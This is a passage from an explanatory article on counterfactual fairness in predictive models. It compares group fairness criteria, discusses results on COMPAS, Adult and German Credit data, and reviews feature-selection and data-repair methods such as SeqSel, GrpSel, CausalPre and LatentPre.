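repayment ← finances → S ← A

The path from A to finances is open because of S, so demographic parity fails. Repayment is not on that path, so conditioning on it does not block the path, and equalized odds fails too. But finances are a non-collider on the only path between A and repayment. Conditioning on a prediction that preserves the information in finances therefore blocks that path, so the prediction satisfies calibration.

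Suppose half of each group has good finances, and people with good finances repay 90% of the time while others repay 60% of the time. In group a, 40% of people join the bank, whatever their finances. In group b, 40% of those with good finances join, but only 10% of the rest do. The bank predicts repayment for customers with good finances.

The table gives the results for all three examples, with group a first:

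| | Biased label | Selection on label | Selection on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 50%, 50% | 33%, 52% | 50%, 80% |
| Positive predictions when the label is positive | 75%, 75% | 80%, 80% | 60%, 86% |
| Positive predictions when the label is negative | 44%, 39% | 10%, 10% | 20%, 50% |
| Positive labels when the prediction is positive | 30%, 45% | 80%, 92% | 90%, 90% |
| Positive labels when the prediction is negative | 10%, 15% | 10%, 25% | 60%, 60% |

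(In the biased-label column, the predictor violates equalized odds only among people with no recorded offence. The police in the example never record an offence that did not happen, and they are no more likely to record one by a young person.)

Counterfactual fairness therefore corresponds to demographic parity when the label is biased, equalized odds when the sample is selected on the label, and calibration when it is selected on the features. Anthis and Veitch state each correspondence as an "if and only if", so under their assumptions a predictor that satisfies the matching criterion is also counterfactually fair.

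The calibration case needs more care than the other two because the proof conditions on the unaffected features instead of the prediction. It therefore does not cover a yes-or-no decision that discards some of the information in those features. The converse can fail. Suppose the bank gave a different score to each combination of finances and hair colour. Each score would still correspond to only one set of finances, so Y ⊥ A | Ŷ would hold, even though hair colour is a descendant of race and the score is not counterfactually fair. Requiring each score to equal the actual chance of repayment would solve the problem here, because hair colour does not change that chance.

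Real data can have both problems. The COMPAS data contain only people the police arrested. If arrests depend on both race and age, the sample is selected on a feature, and the label may be biased too. With both problems, a counterfactually fair score would fail demographic parity and equalized odds, because race is connected to age through a path that does not include the label. It would also fail calibration, because of the arrow from race to the label.

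### A test on census data

Anthis and Veitch also prove that a counterfactually fair predictor can be the most accurate one for a population without the selection. When selection depends on features, this is possible because the bank's customers repay at the same rate as other people with the same finances, so what the model learns from customers applies to everyone. When selection depends on the label, the label must also be equally common with and without the selection. They found no similarly simple conditions for a biased label.

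They tested this on the Adult dataset, which contains American census records and a label for high income. They used an artificial protected attribute, A, which they assigned at random, with half the people getting 0 and half getting 1. To give A an effect on the features, they changed the recorded race to "Other" for 80% of people with A = 1. They then created three biased versions of the data, one for each graph.

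On each version they trained a model with A, a model without A, and a counterfactually fair one. The fair model averages the first model's predictions for A = 1 and A = 0, weighted by each group's share of the population, which is also how insurers calculate the aware price. Each cell shows accuracy on the biased data, then on the original data:

| Bias | With A | Without A | Counterfactually fair | Trained on the original data |
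|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased label | 82.8%, 80.3% | 79.6%, 81.1% | 77.0%, 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on label | 87.7%, 85.7% | 86.9%, 86.5% | 86.1%, 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on features | 86.6%, 87.0% | 65.6%, 87.0% | 86.6%, 87.0% | 86.8% |

The 65.6% is probably a misprint for something like 86.6%, since the other two models reach that figure on the same data and this model matches them on the original data.

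When the label is biased, the fair model is the least accurate of the three on the biased data but the most accurate on the original data. It is still almost 5 points less accurate than a model trained on correct labels, because ignoring A does not correct the labels. With selection on the label, the fair model is only about 0.1 points more accurate than the model without A, and with selection on features, the choice of model makes almost no difference.

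The fairness results are clearer. These are the gaps between the groups for the fair model:

| Bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased label | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection on label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on features | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The gap is almost zero exactly where the theorem predicts. But Anthis and Veitch built each dataset to fit its graph, so the experiment confirms the mathematics without showing that real data fit any of the three graphs. The averaging method also depends on the association being purely spurious. It isn't in the red-car example, so the aware price was too high for one race.

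### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claim that the two criteria are basically equivalent whatever the graph, a much broader claim than Anthis and Veitch make.

Counterfactual fairness uncontroversially implies demographic parity in the standard case, where A is a root and the predictor uses only background variables that are independent of A, because the prediction is then also independent of A. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this implication for the Berkeley graph without hidden common causes, so evidence against demographic parity there is also evidence against counterfactual fairness.

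For the other half, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They define each person's background variable U as that predictor's output and predict U. If we change the person's race and hold U fixed, the prediction stays the same. They acknowledge that this works because they can choose the causal model, and that demographic parity may not be enough when the model is given in advance.

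Silva objects that this U is only a mathematical construct. Calling it a background variable does not show that it would be the same if the person's race were different. His counterexample is essentially the group-mean adjustment from the loan problem, which satisfies demographic parity. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups.

In Silva's model, if someone from group a scored 2 points above the mean, their adjusted score in group b would average 2ρ, with variance 1 − ρ². Here ρ is the correlation between a person's scores under the two values of A. If ρ is 1, the prediction stays at 2 and is counterfactually fair, but if ρ is 0.5, it would average 1 in group b. We never see the same person's score in both groups, so we cannot learn ρ from any data, even from an experiment that assigned people to groups at random.

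Counterfactual fairness does not imply demographic parity either. Silva points to graphs in which the predictor uses a variable that is associated with A but not affected by it, like the traffic tickets in the religion example.

Silva's counterexamples are compatible with Anthis and Veitch's "if and only if" because that result's assumptions exclude both. In the tickets example, religion is not a root of the causal graph. In the other, the adjusted score satisfies demographic parity only because two effects of A cancel out, which violates faithfulness. Silva compares a similar construction to "creating an unfaithful distribution".

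Anthis and Veitch suggest that developers could use existing tools for group fairness to achieve counterfactual fairness. But these tools search for any accurate predictor with a small gap between groups, so they can accept one in which A's influences cancel. Veitch and colleagues also warn that the group criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because it concerns distributions while counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. A developer who trusts the graph can therefore reject a predictor that fails the group criterion, but passing is weak evidence of counterfactual fairness.

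Selection can undermine the uncontroversial half too. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows this with law-school applicants. Sex at birth is close to random, so we can reasonably assume that men in general, had they been born female, would have had the same range of grades as women. This may not hold for men who applied to law school, since some of them might never have taken the entrance exam as women. Applying is a collider between sex and the grades a person would have had as a man or as a woman, and the dataset conditions on it by including only applicants. Fawkes and colleagues prove that true counterfactual fairness guarantees demographic parity in such a dataset only if selection leaves sex independent of these potential grades.

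They also found a way to show that this independence fails. It requires that being male instead of female would multiply every woman's chance of being in the dataset by the same factor. In the Adult data, this factor would have to be about 2.1, because men are so overrepresented. But fixed rules determined which census records went into the dataset, so any woman in the census who met the rules was certain to be included. As a man, she would have needed a 210% chance. (The experiment above avoids this problem because its protected attribute is simulated.)

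### Bounds for COMPAS

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimated counterfactual effects on actual COMPAS scores without assuming exact equations. They first ran FCI, an algorithm that infers causal graphs from data and allows for hidden common causes. They then used background knowledge, such as the fact that prior offences cannot affect a person's race, to settle what FCI could not. Where FCI's output allowed for a hidden common cause, they included one.

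In the resulting graph, age affects the score directly and through the criminal record, while sex affects it only through the record. Race has no directed path to the score and is associated with it only through hidden common causes.

Many models fit the same graph and data but imply different counterfactuals. Rho and colleagues prove that hidden variables with a limited number of values can represent all of them. For race, 17 values per hidden variable are enough. They drew 4,000 models that fit the data and reported the range that contained 95% of the results. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of path contributes to the gap in the chance of a score above 5. "Spurious" refers to backdoor paths.

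| Comparison | Gap | Direct | Through the record | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants minus others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men minus women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The ranges for age and sex are too wide to conclude much from. Age seems to lower the score directly, but this finding is not robust. Another of the paper's estimates of the direct effect ranges from −23.5 to 0.1 points, and an average over all defendants ranges from −0.4 to 9.8, which is mostly positive.

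Rho and colleagues also tested counterfactual fairness for subgroups of defendants defined by their records. Among women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, the chance of a high score would have been 7.9 to 47.4 percentage points higher if they had been men. Among women charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences, it would have been 2.0 to 40.8 points lower. For defendants under 30 with more than two prior offences, being older would have raised the chance by 2.9 to 36.7 points if the charge was a misdemeanour and by 1.2 to 25.4 points if it was a felony. COMPAS therefore fails counterfactual fairness for sex and age, at least for these defendants.

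It passes for race, even though Black defendants are 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The effect of race is zero because the graph has no directed path from race to the score, so the result is only as reliable as the decision to leave such paths out. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for the same county includes them, and they found that race affects the score along those paths.

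Rho and colleagues do not think the zero shows that COMPAS is fair. They argue that a backdoor path should count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output, because the algorithm could infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against Black defendants. They also caution that another causal discovery algorithm might infer a different graph. Because they compared Black defendants with everyone else, they add that the results do not apply to, for example, Hispanic defendants.

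The hidden common causes are a harder problem because, in America, the race a child is born into is correlated with the family's education, income and neighbourhood. Fawkes and colleagues left race out of their analysis for this reason, and note that adding the parents' race to the graph only moves the problem back a generation. If growing up in a heavily policed neighbourhood is part of what race means, some of the 25 points are an effect of race and COMPAS fails, but if the neighbourhood is a separate cause, the points are spurious and it passes.

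## Credit, medical and census data: choosing features when the graph is unknown

People who debate COMPAS have causal graphs to work from, but most organisations have only a table of data. The German Credit dataset, for example, lists 20 attributes of 1,000 loan applicants, and nobody knows for certain which attributes affect which. An analyst can still test the data for the independences that a graph would imply, or try to learn part of the graph.

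### Independence tests in place of a graph

In *Fair Data Integration*, Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) take the first route. They start with a protected attribute, a few features already judged admissible, and a set of candidate features. As in the university drop-out example, their goal is that changing the protected attribute should not change the predictions if the admissible features are fixed by intervention. Their algorithm, SeqSel, has two phases.

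1. Keep a candidate if it is independent of the protected attribute given some subset of the admissible features. The subset may be empty.
2. Of the remaining candidates, keep those that are independent of the label given the admissible features and everything kept in phase 1.

The analyst discards the rest. The protected attribute is necessary only for choosing features, because the finished model does not use it.

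If faithfulness holds, phase 1 rejects any candidate that race would still affect if we fixed the admissible features. For such a candidate, a directed path must lead from race to the candidate without passing through any admissible feature. A directed path has no colliders, so this one stays open when the analyst conditions on any subset of the admissible features. By faithfulness, the candidate then depends on race in every test and fails phase 1.

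Trying the empty subset also keeps SeqSel from wrongly rejecting school attendance in the admissions example, where attendance depended on race only among applicants with the same test score.

Phase 2 can keep features that look unacceptable. Take the loan graph and treat the credit rating as admissible. The interest rate passes phase 1, and hair colour fails because race affects it directly. But hair colour adds no information about repayment once the lender knows the rating and the interest rate, so it passes phase 2. The justification is that an optimal predictor would ignore it:

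P(repays | rating, interest rate, hair colour) = P(repays | rating, interest rate)

If race also affected repayment through postcode, hair colour would help predict repayment as a stand-in for race. Both postcode and hair colour would then fail phase 2.

Real models, however, are not optimal. If a lender fits a straight line to a curved relationship between rating and repayment, hair colour may help reduce the remaining errors. Galhotra and colleagues note that in practice a classifier can use the phase 2 features to predict better, but their proof does not cover such a classifier. These features are not requisite, in the sense used for the music test, so an optimal predictor would lose nothing without them. A cautious lender could therefore stop after phase 1.

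Phase 1 also misses some safe features. Suppose schools assign applicants to mathematics classes by test score and conscientiousness:

race → test score → mathematics class

test score ← conscientiousness → mathematics class

If the university conditions on nothing, the first path connects race to the class. Conditioning on the score blocks that path but opens a second one, because the score is also a collider between race and conscientiousness. The class fails both tests, even though race would not influence it if the university fixed everyone's score. Galhotra and colleagues prove that such features are safe, but recognising them requires an intervention or knowledge of the graph. SeqSel missed one such feature in a simulated graph with 1,000 variables.

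### Testing features in groups

For each candidate feature, SeqSel may have to try every subset of the admissible features. The number of subsets doubles with each admissible feature, reaching 1,024 with ten. A second algorithm, GrpSel, reduces the number of tests by checking many candidates at once. If a group passes, GrpSel keeps every feature in it. Otherwise it splits the group in half at random and tests each half, continuing down to single features if necessary.

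Suppose one of 1,024 candidates fails and the analyst uses a single conditioning set. Phase 1 then takes 21 tests: one for the full group and two at each of the ten levels below it. Testing each candidate separately would take 1,024 tests. The advantage disappears if many candidates fail, because GrpSel then has to split most of the groups.

Galhotra and colleagues tried both algorithms on several public datasets, after adding new features that combined existing ones. The medical data come from a survey of American patients, and the task is to predict hospital visits. The last two columns show how much information the labels and GrpSel's predictions carry about the protected attribute once the admissible features are known.

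| Dataset | Protected attribute | Admissible features | Tests: SeqSel, GrpSel | Information in labels | Information in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, first version | Race | Arthritis diagnosis | 343, 247 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Medical, second version | Race | Arthritis diagnosis, mental health | 420, 390 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| German Credit | Being younger than average | Account status | 525, 81 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
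| COMPAS | Race | Time of leaving jail | 257, 83 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

On the Adult census data, SeqSel needed 125 tests and GrpSel 23, and the information fell from 0.03 to 0.01.

The researchers compared these models with four others. A model with every feature was the most accurate, but it had the largest odds difference, which measures how far true and false positive rates differ between groups. A model with only the admissible features was fair but much less accurate. Hamlet, a third approach that drops features that add little accuracy, did not improve fairness. For the fourth, the researchers trained a model to predict the protected attribute and removed the features it relied on most, but some of the sensitive information remained.

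SeqSel and GrpSel lost little accuracy. As the researchers varied the threshold for the independence tests, accuracy stayed at 83–84% on the medical data and 73–76% on German Credit. The German Credit result is only 3–6 percentage points better than approving everyone, since 70% of the applicants are good risks. The German Credit test set also had only 200 people, or an average of 50 in each combination of age group and outcome. Two groups of that size, both with true rates of 50%, would differ by about 8 percentage points on average by chance.

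On COMPAS, every method left a larger gap in error rates, because the admissible feature is correlated with race. Galhotra and colleagues use the odds difference as a stand-in for causal fairness because, they argue, causal fairness implies group fairness. But that implication fails when an admissible feature depends on the protected attribute, as the credit rating does in the loan graph. The gap on COMPAS may therefore result only from someone's decision to treat an influence of race as admissible, so it doesn't show that the algorithms chose the wrong features.

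### Features that are safe alone but not together

Both algorithms can fail on the coin-toss example from the first section. Its two features are X and X′ = A xor X, which is 1 if X differs from A and 0 if they match. Each feature is independent of A, but together they determine it.

SeqSel tests X and X′ separately and keeps both. GrpSel first tests them together and finds that the pair depends on A, which is enough evidence not to keep both. But it then splits the pair, tests each feature alone, and keeps both because each one passes.

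The algorithms rely on a rule called the composition axiom:

If X ⊥ A | Z and X′ ⊥ A | Z, then (X, X′) ⊥ A | Z

This holds for d-separation, because a set of variables is d-separated from A exactly when each member is. It therefore holds for every distribution that is faithful to its graph, but it can fail for others, such as the one above. The reverse rule, that if a group is independent of A then so is each member, holds for every distribution. GrpSel relies on the reverse rule when it accepts a whole group, and needs composition when it combines groups that passed separately.

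An exact xor is rare, but something close to it causes the same problem in a finite dataset. If X is 1 in 51% of cases, X′ is 1 in 51% of cases when A is 0 and 49% when A is 1. X′ then depends on A, so phase 1 would reject it given enough data. But a standard correlation test on 800 records, at the 1% significance level, would miss the difference about 98% of the time. The analyst would need about 37,000 records to detect it 90% of the time.

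Constructed features can create a similar problem. Suppose a lender treats income as admissible and adds a feature that divides each applicant's income by the median in their neighbourhood. This ratio may have the same distribution in every racial group and so pass phase 1. But a model with both income and the ratio can calculate the neighbourhood's median income, which may be a good proxy for race. A lender can guard against this by training a model to predict race from all the chosen features together, including the admissible ones, and checking whether it does better than a model with only the admissible ones. (Colliders like the test score in the attendance example can still cause false alarms.)

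### How often the tests are wrong

An independence test can wrongly reject a safe feature or wrongly accept an unsafe one. Galhotra and colleagues measured the first error on simulated data with 1,000 records. With 500 features, SeqSel dropped about five that were independent of the protected attribute, roughly what a 1% significance level would produce. With 1,000 features, it dropped about 47, far more than the significance level alone can explain. GrpSel made no such mistakes with up to 900 features, and fewer than five with 1,000.

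These mistakes reduce accuracy, whereas accepting an unsafe feature makes the predictor less fair. The features described in the first section have averages that differ between two equally sized groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, a correlation of about 0.1 with group membership. With 800 training records, as in the German Credit experiment, a correlation test at the 1% level would miss such a feature about 40% of the time. If the lender had 100 independent features like this, about 40 would pass, and a model could combine them to guess a person's group correctly 74% of the time.

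GrpSel would detect the combined signal in a large group, but many features could still pass once it had split the group and tested them individually. More data would help. With 7,915 records, as in the medical training data, the test would almost never miss a correlation of 0.1. A stricter significance level would let more of them pass, because it makes dependence harder to detect. A long list of admissible features would have the same effect, since a candidate needs to pass with only one subset of that list.

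### Learning part of the graph

The other route is to infer the graph from the same kinds of tests. The difficulty is that different graphs can imply the same independences. Suppose an insurer finds that religion and traffic tickets are associated, but independent among people who live in the same region. It also knows that region can affect tickets but not the reverse. Two graphs remain:

religion → region → tickets

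religion ← region → tickets

Tickets are a descendant of religion in the first graph but not in the second. No amount of data on these three variables can distinguish the two graphs. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. Researchers draw the class as one graph, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every member and a plain line where it differs. A collider between two variables that are not directly connected is easier to identify, because it implies different independences from a chain or a common cause.

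In 2022, Zuo, Wei and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, showed how to choose features from such a class. They sort each feature into one of three types:

- a definite descendant of the protected attribute, if it is a descendant in every graph that remains;
- a definite non-descendant, if it is a descendant in none of them;
- a possible descendant, if the graphs disagree.

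The stricter method, Fair, uses only definite non-descendants, so it guarantees counterfactual fairness if the class is right. FairRelax also uses possible descendants, which improves accuracy but may violate counterfactual fairness. In the insurance example, region and tickets are both possible descendants, so Fair excludes them and FairRelax includes them.

If the protected attribute is a root, meaning that it has no causes in the graph, the uncertainty about its descendants disappears. Suppose religion is a root. The line between religion and region must then point towards region. The line between region and tickets must point towards tickets, even without the insurer's background knowledge, because otherwise region would be a collider and we would have detected this in the data. The same reasoning applies along longer paths, and Zuo and colleagues prove that no feature is left as only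 a possible descendant.

They consider the root assumption realistic for attributes such as sex, which education and salary cannot cause. But when it holds and no hidden cause connects the protected attribute to the features, the analyst hardly needs to learn a graph. By the descendant rule from the loan example, a feature is then a descendant of the protected attribute exactly when the two are dependent without conditioning on anything. The analyst can check this with one test per feature, which is the same procedure as phase 1 of SeqSel with no admissible features.

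Hidden common causes are also a problem for this route, because Zuo and colleagues assume that there are none and that the sample has no selection bias. If ancestry affects both religion and region, and the insurer treats religion as a root, it will wrongly classify region as a descendant. This error is on the side of caution, but it may exclude useful features. The COMPAS data violate the assumption of no selection bias because they include only people the police arrested.

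### Graphs over clusters of variables

Learning a graph with many variables takes many tests, and their errors accumulate. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, reduces the number of tests by grouping related variables, such as marital status and family relationship, into clusters and learning only how the clusters are connected. The user chooses the clusters. The method assumes that the arrows between them do not form a cycle, that faithfulness holds, and that there are no hidden common causes.

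The method estimates how predictions would change if someone set the protected attribute to a different value, and penalises the model for any change rather than excluding features. The estimate must block the backdoor paths from the protected attribute, usually by adjusting for its parents. If the learned graph doesn't show the direction of some lines, the parents are uncertain. The method then lists every possible set of parents, adds further clusters where these are not enough to block the paths, and penalises the largest change that any set implies. In some simulations with dense graphs, it had to consider 64 sets.

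Chikahara tested this on three datasets: Adult, with sex and race as protected attributes; German Credit, with sex and age; and records of 32,593 Open University students, with disability. Each cell gives the AUC, then the unfairness. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Unfairness is 0 if setting the protected attribute to different values would not change the distribution of predictions.

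| Model | Adult | German Credit | Open University |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.874, 0.030 | 0.762, 0.173 | 0.697, 0.061 |
| Protected attributes removed | 0.805, 0.018 | 0.695, 0.101 | 0.654, 0.004 |
| Definite descendants removed | 0.815, 0.026 | 0.726, 0.085 | 0.654, 0.004 |
| Cluster method | 0.829, 0.014 | 0.760, 0.065 | 0.660, 0.001 |
| Only non-descendants | 0.709, 0.000 | 0.582, 0.000 | 0.628, 0.000 |

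The bottom row applies the descendant rule to graphs from earlier papers. On German Credit, the resulting model is only slightly better than guessing, much as the lender in the loan example had only the interest rate left. Removing only the definite descendants in the learned graph preserves more accuracy, but leaves most of the unfairness on Adult and half of it on German Credit. The cluster method does better on average, although its advantage on Adult is small compared with the variation between runs. All the unfairness figures depend on the graphs from earlier papers, which may be wrong.

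Simulated data avoid this last problem because the true graph is known. Chikahara generated 20 datasets of each size, each with 5,000 records, and compared how methods performed with the true equivalence class and with one they had learned. The methods included two from 2024, ε-IFair, by Zuo and others, and ℓ-IFair, which considers several possible sets of parents. Both learn graphs over single variables. The table shows the average unfairness when all relationships were linear. Where there are two figures, the first is for the true class.

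| Method | 15 variables | 30 variables | 45 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.259 | 0.229 | 0.081 |
| Protected attributes removed | 0.071 | 0.062 | 0.046 |
| ε-IFair | 0.012, 0.069 | 0.014, 0.071 | 0.018, 0.040 |
| ℓ-IFair | 0.019, 0.069 | 0.018, 0.072 | 0.010, 0.052 |
| Cluster method | 0.021, 0.060 | 0.014, 0.056 | 0.013, 0.020 |

Every method was much fairer than removing the protected attributes when it used the true class, but most of that advantage disappeared with a learned class. Only the cluster method with 45 variables remained clearly fairer on average, and its results varied widely between datasets. Learning the graph still had some value, since ε-IFair and the cluster method predicted more accurately than the model without the protected attributes.

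Using a mistaken graph can also make a predictor less fair than using no graph. When Chikahara made the simulated graphs denser, with 15 clusters and linear relationships, ε-IFair had an unfairness of 0.302, compared with 0.061 for a model with all the features and no fairness constraint. Even with the true class, ε-IFair had an unfairness of 0.108. It assumes that the direction of every line at the protected attribute is known, and these graphs violated that assumption. The cluster method had an unfairness of 0.020.

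Chikahara also tried clusters that broke the rule against cycles. The cluster method was then about as unfair as a model without the protected attributes. Its unfairness score was 0.072 with five clusters and 0.027 with fifteen, compared with 0.071 and 0.035 for the other model. Poorly chosen clusters may therefore remove most of the benefit, though in this test they did not make predictions much less fair than the other model's.

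### Repairing the data instead

Some researchers change the training data so that any reasonably accurate model trained on it will be fair. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) does this without a graph, but someone still has to specify which features are admissible, inadmissible or unrelated to the protected attribute.

CausalPre first approximates the joint distribution of the features using small overlapping groups of them. It then generates new records from this approximation, drawing each label from its distribution given only admissible and unrelated features. For example, hiring records for manual work might show that employers favoured men regardless of strength. Some earlier methods could make these data look fair by changing the recorded strengths so that all the men were strong and all the women weak. CausalPre keeps the realistic spread of strength in each sex and changes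 the recorded hiring decisions.

Zheng and colleagues measured discrimination by comparing groups' odds of a positive prediction among people with the same admissible features. On a census dataset with 196,130 records, CausalPre reduced this measure by 59% to 77%, depending on the model type, and the AUC fell by less than 0.7%. The repair took under two minutes.

However, drawing labels from admissible features can preserve bias that is correlated with those features. If CausalPre drew new scores in the CV example from degree alone, mathematicians would still score higher than statisticians, although the reviewers valued the two degrees equally. The discrimination measure would not detect this because it compares men and women with the same degree.

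Methods that repair the data may also fail when conditions change. Galhotra and colleagues changed how strongly the protected attribute affected the label in simulated test data. The odds difference stayed at zero for SeqSel and GrpSel but rose by up to 15% for earlier repair methods.

In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) introduce LatentPre, a successor to CausalPre that deals with features that are hard to classify. Their example is a postcode in a town that depends on one factory. The postcode is correlated with race, but if the factory is about to close, the postcode also predicts loan defaults that applicants' current wealth does not predict. LatentPre blocks the postcode's own influence on the label and adds an unobserved variable for local economic conditions, which it estimates from the data.

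To simulate uncertainty about features, the researchers randomly selected useful features that were admissible or unrelated and labelled them inadmissible. They relabelled one feature each in Adult and COMPAS and six in the larger census dataset. LatentPre reduced discrimination by 80% on Adult, 46% on COMPAS and 77% on the census data, while the AUC fell by 0.2%, 0.5% and 4.2%. When they deleted features instead, discrimination fell by 75%, 50% and 83%. They attribute the weaker results on COMPAS to its small size and to the strong correlation between its useful and sensitive information.

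LatentPre assumes that the unobserved variable is independent of race. In the factory town, this means the risk of closure must be the same for every racial group. If Black applicants more often live in towns with failing factories, the assumption is false, and the lender must again decide whether local economic conditions are an admissible reason to refuse a loan.
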